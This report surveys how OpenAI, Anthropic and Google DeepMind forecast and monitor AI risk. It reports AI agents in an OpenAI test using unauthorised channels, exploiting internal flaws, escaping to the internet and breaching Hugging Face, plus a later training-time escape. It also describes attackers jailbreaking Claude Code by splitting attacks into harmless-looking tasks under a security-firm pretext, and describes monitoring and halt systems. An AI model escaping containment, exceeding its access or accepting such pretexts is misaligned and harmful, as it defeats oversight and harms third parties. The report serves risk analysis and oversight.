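OpenAI can test its next model during training and watch what customers do with the current one, whereas a ministry planning for 2030 has to guess how capable the next AI models will be. OpenAI uses this information over several time horizons. Investigators look for abuse that is under way or about to start, and a safety framework sets conditions for the models of the coming months. Since August 2026, a small team has also studied how AI might change society in the long run.

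### Watching for abuse

OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations group looks for people who misuse the company's products. Its Strategic Intelligence and Analysis team monitors and forecasts abuse, geopolitical risks and other threats, according to OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Quantitative Intelligence Analyst*. Much of the public information about the group's methods comes from such advertisements, which show what OpenAI intended when it was hiring, but not whether the new staff used these methods or whether the forecasts came true.

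The most detailed is OpenAI's *Quantitative Threat Forecasting Analyst* (2025), posted in June 2025. OpenAI wanted forecasts that would support both quick responses to abuse and longer-term decisions about how to detect it. The analyst would use four kinds of method:

- **Anomaly detection** finds behaviour that differs from normal use, such as an account that suddenly sends thousands of nearly identical requests.
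- **Bayesian models** start with an estimate and revise it as evidence comes in. They suit threats with few known cases, because one new case changes the estimate without replacing it.
- **Survival analysis** estimates how long it will take for something to happen.
- **Monte Carlo simulation** runs a model of a threat thousands of times with randomly varied inputs, to see how often rare but very harmful outcomes occur.

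Survival analysis relies on the hazard rate, the rate at which an event happens among cases where it has not happened yet. Suppose OpenAI wants to know how long a new safeguard will last before criminals get round it. It has records of ten earlier safeguards, of which five failed and five still work. The ten were in use for a combined 50 months before they failed or the records ended. The hazard rate is 5/50, or 0.1 failures per month. The calculation includes the five working safeguards because leaving out their months would make the rate look too high.

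If the hazard rate stays constant, the chance that a safeguard fails within t months is 1 − e^(−0.1t), which is 45% for six months. If a replacement takes three months to build, the old safeguard has a 26% chance of failing first. If a new hacking tool doubles the rate, that chance rises to 45%.

Five failures are very little evidence, though. The true rate could plausibly be from about 0.03 to 0.23 per month, which puts the six-month risk between 18% and 75%. Attackers also learn, so a rate measured under last year's safeguards may not hold for this year's. The method should work much better for common fraud than for rare catastrophes.

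Other advertisements suggest that OpenAI wants both quick analysis and earlier warning. OpenAI's *Technical Intelligence Analyst* describes a job building dashboards and tools for rapid work on emerging risks, while the quantitative intelligence analyst would look for early signs of harms that nobody measures yet. OpenAI's *Strategic Narrative and Impact Lead, Intelligence and Investigations* describes a job turning the results into briefings for the company's leaders and for governments. None of these advertisements specifies how far ahead the forecasts should reach.

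OpenAI has published reports on malicious use since February 2024. They cover secret campaigns to influence public opinion, hacking, scams and surveillance by authoritarian governments. They mainly describe cases where the company has already found the culprits and closed their accounts, so they are better evidence of how people misuse AI than of how common misuse is or will become.

OpenAI also sees only part of what attackers do. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes attackers using AI to improve phishing, research targets, write malware faster and avoid detection. It adds that they spread their work over several models, accounts and platforms, and it calls for AI companies to share information faster. A group that plans an attack with ChatGPT and writes the malware with an open-weight model may look harmless to OpenAI.

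OpenAI was seeing more attempts at misuse in November 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The rise in detected attempts could be due to more criminals, more customers or better detection, and a forecaster would need to separate these before extending the trend.

### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident involving OpenAI's own AI agents tested its near-term monitoring in July 2026. While the company was testing how well several models could hack, the agents communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared internal systems, reached the internet and broke into other organisations' systems, including Hugging Face's. According to OpenAI, an unreleased research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible.

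| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents use a shared internal system to communicate in ways OpenAI did not expect |
| Early July | Agents compromise that system and cause an outage |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's main systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
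| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |

Hugging Face, the victim, detected and stopped the attack. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement by the time OpenAI came forward, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It had also reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

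OpenAI had about two months of warning before the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs or failed to act on them. The messages in May may have looked like a curiosity at the time. OpenAI had less excuse for its handling of the outage in early July, because by then agents had broken into one of its own systems. It needed to treat the agents' behaviour as a warning, and not only repair the flaw they had used, because it found that they later escaped through a separate flaw that nobody had known about.

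The abuse investigators' advertised work concerns products and outside threats, and these agents were running in an internal test, so this doesn't show that the investigators did their job badly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), its rules for dangerous capabilities, warned that a model able to get past isolation or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. Another part of the company had predicted this kind of failure 15 months ahead, but OpenAI had no effective alarm when it happened.

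OpenAI's capability testing added to the risk, because it involves running a model with weakened safeguards inside the company before anyone knows what the model can do. To find out what a determined criminal could get from a model, the company tests versions that rarely refuse. This is sensible, since a refusal reveals little about whether the model could do the task.

### New monitoring and training rules

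OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring to cover evaluations, internal use of its coding tool, Codex, and all advanced reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, software looks for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity, and other models review its reasoning and use of tools. AI agents can then read the full record and decide whether to alert a person. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the monitoring needs about 20% more computing power.

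OpenAI replayed the July activity through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That would have been plenty of time to stop them. But OpenAI had already studied the attack in detail before this test, so catching it is weak evidence that the system would catch a different one.

A second escape provides better evidence. On 20 September a model in training used a network configuration error to reach the internet. Business Today reports that the system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Catching one new case quickly is encouraging, though the model still got out. It also doesn't show how many false alarms staff have to review, and too many would slow their response to a real escape.

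OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The company has also built a control room that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. With the September response times, a person who ordered a halt immediately could stop a model less than 20 minutes after it escaped. In most cases the decision will probably take longer than the technical steps, because stopping a large training run is expensive and the alert may be false.

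OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out further changes in November 2026. Models in training no longer have live access to the internet, and staff have to make a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a model is safe enough for its next stage. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* had announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would examine its models' behaviour, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The four organisations may be able to find out how much the new monitoring misses, which outsiders could not learn from OpenAI's two examples.

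### Thresholds for the next models

The Preparedness Framework covers the period from a model's training to its release. It deals with harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The 2025 version has two capability thresholds in each of three areas:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help to create known threats | Helps experts create a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process for a biological threat without people |
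| Cyber | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without people, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, or for several months produces new generations of models five times as fast as in 2024 |

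A model that reaches the High threshold needs strong safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI must stop developing it until it has specified those safeguards.

Forecasting was a larger part of the original plan. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI promised to forecast risks to gain lead time for safety and security measures. It also planned to study how dangerous capabilities grow with scale and to send its leaders and board a monthly report with early warnings. It would test a model whenever the model's effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) had more than doubled. A tenfold increase includes just over three doublings, so OpenAI would get at least three readings along the way and could see how fast a capability was rising.

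The 2025 version no longer requires a monthly forecasting report, and its main text mentions forecasts only twice, both times about possible severe risks during development. It relies mainly on automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores that suggest a model may already have reached a capability threshold. A lower alert threshold would give earlier warning and leave more time for new safeguards. OpenAI promises to begin work on safeguards once a model "appears likely" to cross a capability threshold, but outsiders can't tell how early that is.

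OpenAI also moved persuasion out of the framework in 2025. Under the earlier rules, it would have tested models before release for abilities such as swaying a national election. Fortune (2025) reports that the company would instead restrict political campaigning and lobbying in its terms of service and look for violations after release. OpenAI therefore relies on monitoring, rather than forecasting, for this kind of misuse. Monitoring is reasonable for small influence campaigns, which the company can detect and stop, but it would give little warning of a model that was suddenly much more persuasive.

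### Biology in 2025

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published on 18 June, said the company expected upcoming models to reach its High capability threshold, but gave no date or probability. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said only that the company expected this of "some of the successors" of its o3 model, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025).

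On 17 July, 29 days later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and treated it as High. Like other developers that year, it did so as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. (A later section covers the evidence on biological uplift.) OpenAI's June forecast was right about how it would classify a coming model, but OpenAI made that decision itself, and the classification did not establish what the model could do.

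It is sensible for OpenAI to classify a model as High before there is proof that novices could use it to make a weapon, since that proof might come from an attack. But this makes the forecasts hard to grade, because a High classification can mean either that the model is dangerous or that the tests are too weak to show it is safe.

The expectation helped OpenAI test its biological safeguards early. By June, it had already put early versions on o3 and other models that were still below the threshold, so it could find faults in its detection systems and review process before it needed them. This practice was valuable because, as Heidecke told Axios, such systems need to be nearly perfect, and even one failure in 100,000 would be too many. Outsiders benefited much less, because a month is enough for a laboratory supplier to brief its staff but not for a government to pass rules on screening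 orders of synthetic DNA.

### Cyber in 2026

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. This too was a precaution, according to the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. In April 2025 the company had predicted that its systems would "soon" be able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm. It first treated a model as High in biology three months after that prediction, and in cyber almost ten months after it. A supplier or ministry preparing for both would have needed to know which would come first.

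On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model, Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold, and it began releasing the model two days later. The August announcement gave the public 27 days' notice of the release, but it reported on a model that already existed. A forecast would have been an estimate, made earlier in the year, of when some model would reach Critical.

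In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets Californian and European rules on AI. The framework's top tier for cyber risk has almost the same definition as Critical. OpenAI committed to considering every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. The framework was an obvious place to estimate when a model would reach the top tier, but it did not do so. Astra reached that tier within four months of publication.

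A company has good reason to be cautious about dates, because it may not know whether a training method will work and an announced date can reveal its plans to competitors. But OpenAI could publish a probability for a period, such as a 40% chance of a Critical cyber model within six months, without describing the model. Over several years, such forecasts would let outsiders check how good its judgement was.

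OpenAI was not fully ready for Astra either. In April 2025 it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical capability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to such a model. Constantin reports that OpenAI was still rewriting its rules on 18 August 2026, eleven days after the warning about Astra. It seems likely that the model already had Critical capabilities in early August, and if so, the update came too late.

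OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet new security controls, paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It is debatable whether this satisfied the 2025 framework, which called for a halt to further development until OpenAI had specified safeguards for Critical models. OpenAI had not yet formally declared Astra Critical, and the pauses gave it time to prepare, but it often treats a threshold as crossed when it can't rule that out. It had also gone from High to Critical in about seven months, and a reliable internal forecast of that interval would have given it reason to finish the rules for Critical models by the spring.

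### Strategic Futures and automated research

OpenAI introduced its Strategic Futures team on 20 August 2026, a year after Tulsi Gabbard announced the closure of the US government's Strategic Futures Group. OpenAI's team has a narrower question than the government group had, and no stated forecast horizon. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) asks how to restructure a free society so that people keep their rights and influence as AI transforms it. The post gives Dean Ball's own views rather than the company's.

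Ball is mainly concerned that AI could remove a long-standing limit on power. Rulers have always needed soldiers and police to enforce their orders, and workers to pay taxes. If machines can enforce orders and data centres can produce the revenue, a government may no longer need most people's cooperation. Elections could continue while voters lost any real influence. This outcome is uncertain because it requires machines that are capable and cheap enough, and a small group able to control them. Ball does not estimate how likely these conditions are or when they might be met.

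Ball does say that the work will require "a great deal of forecasting". For example, he expects AI to change the structure of companies as much as railways did when they helped to create corporations run by professional managers. Such changes are harder to predict than a test score because they depend on laws, habits and investment as well as technology. The team also has a conflict of interest. Ball writes that no one company should control the economy, but OpenAI, which pays the team, is one of the companies that might gain such power. The team's work will be more credible if it sometimes recommends limits that would cost OpenAI money.

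OpenAI has given dates for one long-range development, the automation of its own research. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced targets of an AI system that could work as a research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. These targets were 11 and 29 months ahead, so even the later one is closer in time horizon to the NCSC's two-year forecasts than to those in Global Trends.

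On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said in its post *Research acceleration* that it had met the first target by its own measurements. It defined the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct the work. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. This does not refute OpenAI's claim, because an intern who needs help can still be useful, but it shows how much the claim depends on OpenAI's definition.

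A target also differs from a forecast because the company can spend more money to meet it or interpret it generously when the date arrives. But OpenAI knows its own plans and controls much of the necessary computing power, so its targets deserve more attention than an outsider's guess.

If the automated researcher OpenAI is targeting for March 2028 is better than human scientists, it will meet the framework's definition of Critical self-improvement. Under the 2025 rules, OpenAI would then have to stop further development unless it had already worked out suitable safeguards, so the target is also a deadline for its safety staff. After its experience with Astra, the company should settle those safeguards well before 2028, since faster research would leave less time to write them later.

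OpenAI does not publish how it divides its staff, money or computing power between these time horizons. The advertisements give salaries, such as $198,000 to $320,000 for the quantitative intelligence analyst, but not team sizes, and Ball says only that his team is small. The 20% of extra computing for the new monitoring shows that near-term work can require a lot of computing power, but there is no comparable figure for long-range research. The company's internal forecasts are also private. If the monthly reports it promised in 2023 still exist, they would show how early it foresaw Astra.

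## Anthropic's misuse reports, risk reports and measures of research speed

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, investigates misuse and tests new models much as OpenAI does. It also tries to measure how much AI is speeding up the company's research. That figure affects every other capability forecast, because if AI helps the next model arrive sooner, forecasts based on trends from earlier years will predict progress that is too slow.

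### How Anthropic finds and reports misuse

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists four sources of leads: automated detection tools, the staff who enforce the company's rules, intelligence partners and public information. Investigators then work out what the user was doing and, if the evidence allows, who the user was. The company bans the accounts, uses the findings to improve its classifiers (programs that flag suspicious requests) and informs governments and other companies when relevant.

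The public is usually the last to learn how Claude has been misused. Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025 and another on 10 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. The latest report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Readers learned of the oldest cases about nine months after the company disrupted them, and of the newest within weeks. The delay matters less to organisations that Anthropic warns privately, but a small firm that relies on public information may face a new method of misuse for months before reading about it.

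Like OpenAI's reports, these don't show how common misuse is, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases. Anthropic also examined a broader sample of 832 accounts that it banned for breaking its rules on hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users are now distinguished by how well they organise AI agents to work together, rather than by technical skill. This sample still includes only people whom Anthropic caught.

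The reports also estimate uplift, which is how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of an attack. Nobody knows what the same hackers would have achieved without Claude, so uplift is much harder to estimate here than in AISI's virus study, where some participants had only the internet.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-known case is a spying operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed on 13 November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the company had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The group targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, and got into a small number of them.

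The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. They split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless and told Claude it was working for a security firm on defensive tests. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, from scouting networks to sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each attack, for example to approve the move from scouting to breaking in. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing passwords that did not work.

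The percentage measures how much labour the attackers saved, not how independently the model acted. Choosing which ministry to attack takes a person a few minutes, while searching its files may take weeks. So the campaign does not refute the NCSC's judgement, six months earlier, that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely up to 2027. But the saving matters for forecasting misuse, because if people do only 10% to 20% of the work, the same team can run five to ten times as many attacks.

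Outsiders could not check the figure, because only Anthropic had the records of what Claude did. AI CERTs mentions researchers who urged caution, citing little independent validation. Security specialists also complained that the report lacked indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let other organisations look for the same attackers in their own networks. The criticism is fair, though a company has little obvious reason to invent a case of criminals fooling its product.

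Anthropic did better in September 2026, when it published such traces for a Russian espionage operation. Microsoft had described one of the methods of the group behind it in July, which gives Anthropic's account some outside support.

### How the method spread

By September 2026, Anthropic was finding attackers of every type it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, using the same operating model as the 2025 campaign. Anyone could download software that reproduced much of it. People still chose the targets and reviewed what the AI agents stole.

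The Russian group had AI agents test whether security products recognised its malware and rebuild it until the products no longer did. Anthropic found that the group had targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion network worked even faster. In one case they went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. In another, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours.

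The November 2025 report came too late to help the original victims, but it gave up to ten months' warning to organisations that criminals attacked with the same method in 2026. A record of past misuse can therefore also serve as a forecast of what less capable groups will do next. Anthropic's tests had already shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months, and it expected them to keep improving, but it wrote in November 2025 that what stood out was how quickly they had been used at scale.

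Forecasters can learn less from these cases about the strongest models. Only one involved a Fable or Mythos model, and it was a case of distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's answers. Anthropic credits its safeguards for the lack of other cases. The safeguards may have worked, but fewer people could use Mythos, and some misuse may have gone undetected.

### When Anthropic has to assess its models

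Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes the policy as the first safety framework of its kind and says 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones.

The policy originally tied assessments to growth in computing power and to elapsed time. The last version before the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), required a full assessment once a model's effective compute had grown fourfold since the previous one, or once six months of other improvements had accumulated. These included better tools and fine-tuning, which can make a model more capable with little extra training. OpenAI's 2023 framework was stricter on computing power, requiring a test at every doubling.

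Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and relies on two kinds of document. Risk Reports assess the dangers of Anthropic's models. The company's announcement, as quoted by AI for Less Suffering, says they appear every three to six months. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out plans for security, alignment (making models behave as intended), safeguards and policy.

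Anthropic also separated its own plans from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to take alone. GovAI thinks being honest about such limits is better than keeping commitments the company would not follow. That is true, but a weaker commitment gives outsiders less reason to expect a warning to change what Anthropic does.

Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. In April, version 3.2 gave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's public mission, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, according to the company's list of updates. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was apparently still current in mid-November.

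A Risk Report mainly describes the present. The August 2026 report covered models as of 15 July, and METR published its review of the section on AI research 16 weeks later, on 5 November. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the task horizon of the best models would have grown by about 70% in that time. The Roadmap covers future work, but only Anthropic's own safety work. In April the company announced that it had met two of its goals by launching a set of ambitious research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Outsiders can use such goals to judge whether Anthropic keeps its promises, but not to predict its models' future capabilities.

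### A doubling in the pace of progress

The policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article with an AI co-author, describes two ways to meet it. A model could become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or AI could help double the pace of progress, so that an index of capabilities that normally rises by 10 points a year would rise by 20.

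Three further conditions apply to the doubling. Anthropic must compare the pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it achieved without such help. AI, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. And continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

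Researchers who work twice as fast do not necessarily double the pace of progress, because they may spend the extra time waiting for computers to finish experiments. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the most capable internal model felt about 12 times as productive as without AI, while the pace of progress had only about doubled. The 12-fold figure comes from informal polls and interviews, which are weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in the company's February 2026 Risk Report. It found the sample and the wording of the questions inadequate, and said the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research.

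For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR researchers spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, to compare how fast the best scores rose before and after October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

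The estimate depends partly on three models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. METR's figure falls to 1.4 when it includes models from every developer. Anthropic may have underestimated its older models' scores, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Its models may also be less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

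Working out the cause is harder still. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old rate, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate. That guess, if right, would satisfy the condition that AI plays a substantial part, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

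| Date in 2026 | Document | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk Report, public version | Less than 2 |
| August | Risk Report, private version | Central estimate just under 2 |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| 10 November | Anthropic's share prospectus | Threshold met, on the basis of expected progress |

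The September figure comes from thezvi's account of the system card. "At least 1.5" is compatible with all the other estimates, so readers could learn little from it about how close Anthropic was to the threshold. But it did show that some forecasts had been too low. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The two August versions differ more than their figures do. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in the private version that it seemed "plausible" that the true figure exceeded 2, although it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The measurement is too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so "about 2" would have been a better description for the public. METR's *Review of the "Risks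 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking they had not.

### Meeting a threshold by forecast

Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in a prospectus, the document a company gives investors before it sells shares. Zinner traces how the text changed. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might notice an acceleration only after it had occurred. On 2 November it added that this had happened before. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed in current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it said the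 model had probably not met the threshold by itself.

The policy allows this because the doubling counts if Anthropic observes or expects it. The rule is sensible because test scores rise only after the research behind them is finished, so a company that waited for a clear trend would start responding months late. However, Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, so nobody can check the forecast.

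Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the company's secrecy in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. This is a good reason to withhold research methods, but a weaker reason to withhold a date or a probability. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

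It is also unclear how much the announcement changes. Anthropic plans to record all critical activity in its AI development, use AI to look for threats from staff and AI systems, and strengthen its security and its alignment tests. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says the company intended to have such steps in place by the time it reached the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic was still evaluating the implications, which suggests the forecast came late for its preparations.

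### The R&D Automation Index

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published a different measure, the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and Anthropic says Claude "leads" such work.

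Anthropic announced that Claude led less than 1% of its AI R&D work in February 2026 and 26% in August. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) covers the announcement.

Anthropic derived the figures by having its own models rate internal messages and documents. A model might overrate work that it or a similar model did. If the same model rated every month's records in the same way, this bias would distort the 26% figure more than it would distort the increase since February. An outside group could test for the bias by having people rate a random sample of the same records.

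The technology writer Ramez Naam has distinguished between a level and a rate. The index measures a level, the share of work that AI leads, whereas the research-speed threshold concerns the rate of progress. If Claude completed its 26% of the work instantly, the other 74% took people as long as before, and no tasks could run in parallel, the whole project would take 74% of the original time, a speed-up of only about 1.35 times. If METR's estimate of 1.9 is right, much of the acceleration must come from work that Claude helps with but does not lead, or from projects that people would otherwise not have attempted.

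The index, like the biology scores in AISI's Trends Report, can't be extrapolated the way a task horizon can. It grew from 1% to 26% in six months, which is 4.7 doublings. If that rate continued, Claude would lead all of Anthropic's research by the middle of November, which METR's findings contradict. The last tasks may be much harder to hand over to Claude than the first, and a small improvement in the model can move a lot of work from AL3 to AL4 at once.

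### Which measures give lead time

The threat reports describe harm that has already begun, so they are the best evidence Anthropic has about misuse. They give advance warning only to people whom other attackers have not yet reached. A company can act on them immediately, for example by searching its network for the traces of attacks published in the reports.

Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents gives much less warning. Anthropic says software checks every action before an agent carries it out. In August the software blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them. A rising share of blocked actions could be a sign that newer models are harder to control, but blocking a dangerous action gives staff only seconds or minutes to respond, which is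 too little time to write new rules.

Measures of research speed should give the longest lead time, because faster research comes before more capable models, and those usually come before misuse. They can also show a large acceleration before AI has fully automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says Anthropic's February Risk Report overlooked that possibility. But the automation index gave no early warning in this case. Test scores began to rise faster around October 2025, and four months later the index was under 1%. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to that early acceleration and that the role of AI grew later. The index might still give warning of a further acceleration, but its history is too short to know.

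Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that public tests cannot show how much AI speeds up its own development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that a runaway acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, but says better access to indicators would still be valuable. It also points out that the public depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. In autumn 2026, METR's researchers could see the scores of three unreleased models, but a ministry trying to judge how long it had to prepare could not.

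## Google DeepMind's early-warning tests

Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, has built its safety rules around alert thresholds, which are test results that a model should reach before it becomes dangerous. Each is set far enough below a capability threshold to leave time to prepare safeguards. An alert covers only what could happen before the next assessment, so its forecast horizon is probably a few months.

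### The parts of the framework

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels". To set one, the company identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then the minimum capabilities it would need to do so. The misuse thresholds cover cyber attacks, large-scale manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Two more thresholds concern AI that speeds up or automates AI research.

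Google DeepMind's early-warning tests measure how close a model is to a capability threshold. A result at the alert threshold means that a model could reach the capability threshold before the company's next full assessment. Google DeepMind then analyses the risk, with outside experts if necessary, and draws up a response plan. Most plans add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring accounts, checking users' identities and protecting the model's weights.

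If the model is still far from the capability threshold, the company may reset the alert instead. This makes sense when the first alert was set too cautiously. But if the company raises the alert every time a model reaches it, the alert will eventually be too close to the threshold to give any warning.

Version 3.1 also introduced "tracked capability levels", for harm that is significant but not severe. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk welcomes this addition but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement, with little outside accountability. The criticism applies to the alerts too, because Google DeepMind chooses the tests, sets the alert and decides what a result means.

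### How often to test

Google DeepMind has changed its rule on testing with each version of the framework:

| Version | Date | When to test |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2024 | After every sixfold growth in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning |
| 2.0 | February 2025 | "Regularly", and when a model may be exceptionally better than earlier ones |
| 3.0 | September 2025 | For a new model's first release outside the company, then after a material gain in ability |
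| 3.1 | April 2026 | Before a new model's first release, then after a gain that could undermine the case for accepting its risks |

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* gave the clearest definition of the safety buffer, the gap between the alert and the capability threshold. The company wanted its tests to trigger the alert before a model came within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of the threshold. Anthropic's 2025 policy required an assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, so its tests would have come more often.

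Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) dropped the fixed intervals and introduced the term "alert threshold". It allowed the company to test more often, or move the alert, if fast progress made the buffer too small. Version 3.0 (2025) tied assessments to releases and gains in ability.

Testing before each release protects the public better than testing on a fixed schedule, because a new model may come out two weeks after the last scheduled tests. Scheduled testing works better for models that stay inside the company, which can also do harm, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Version 3.1 partly addresses the risk from these models by having staff check for large gains in capability after each round of post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model's behaviour. It also lets the company give a model to a few trusted testers without a full assessment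 if its reviewers accept the risk.

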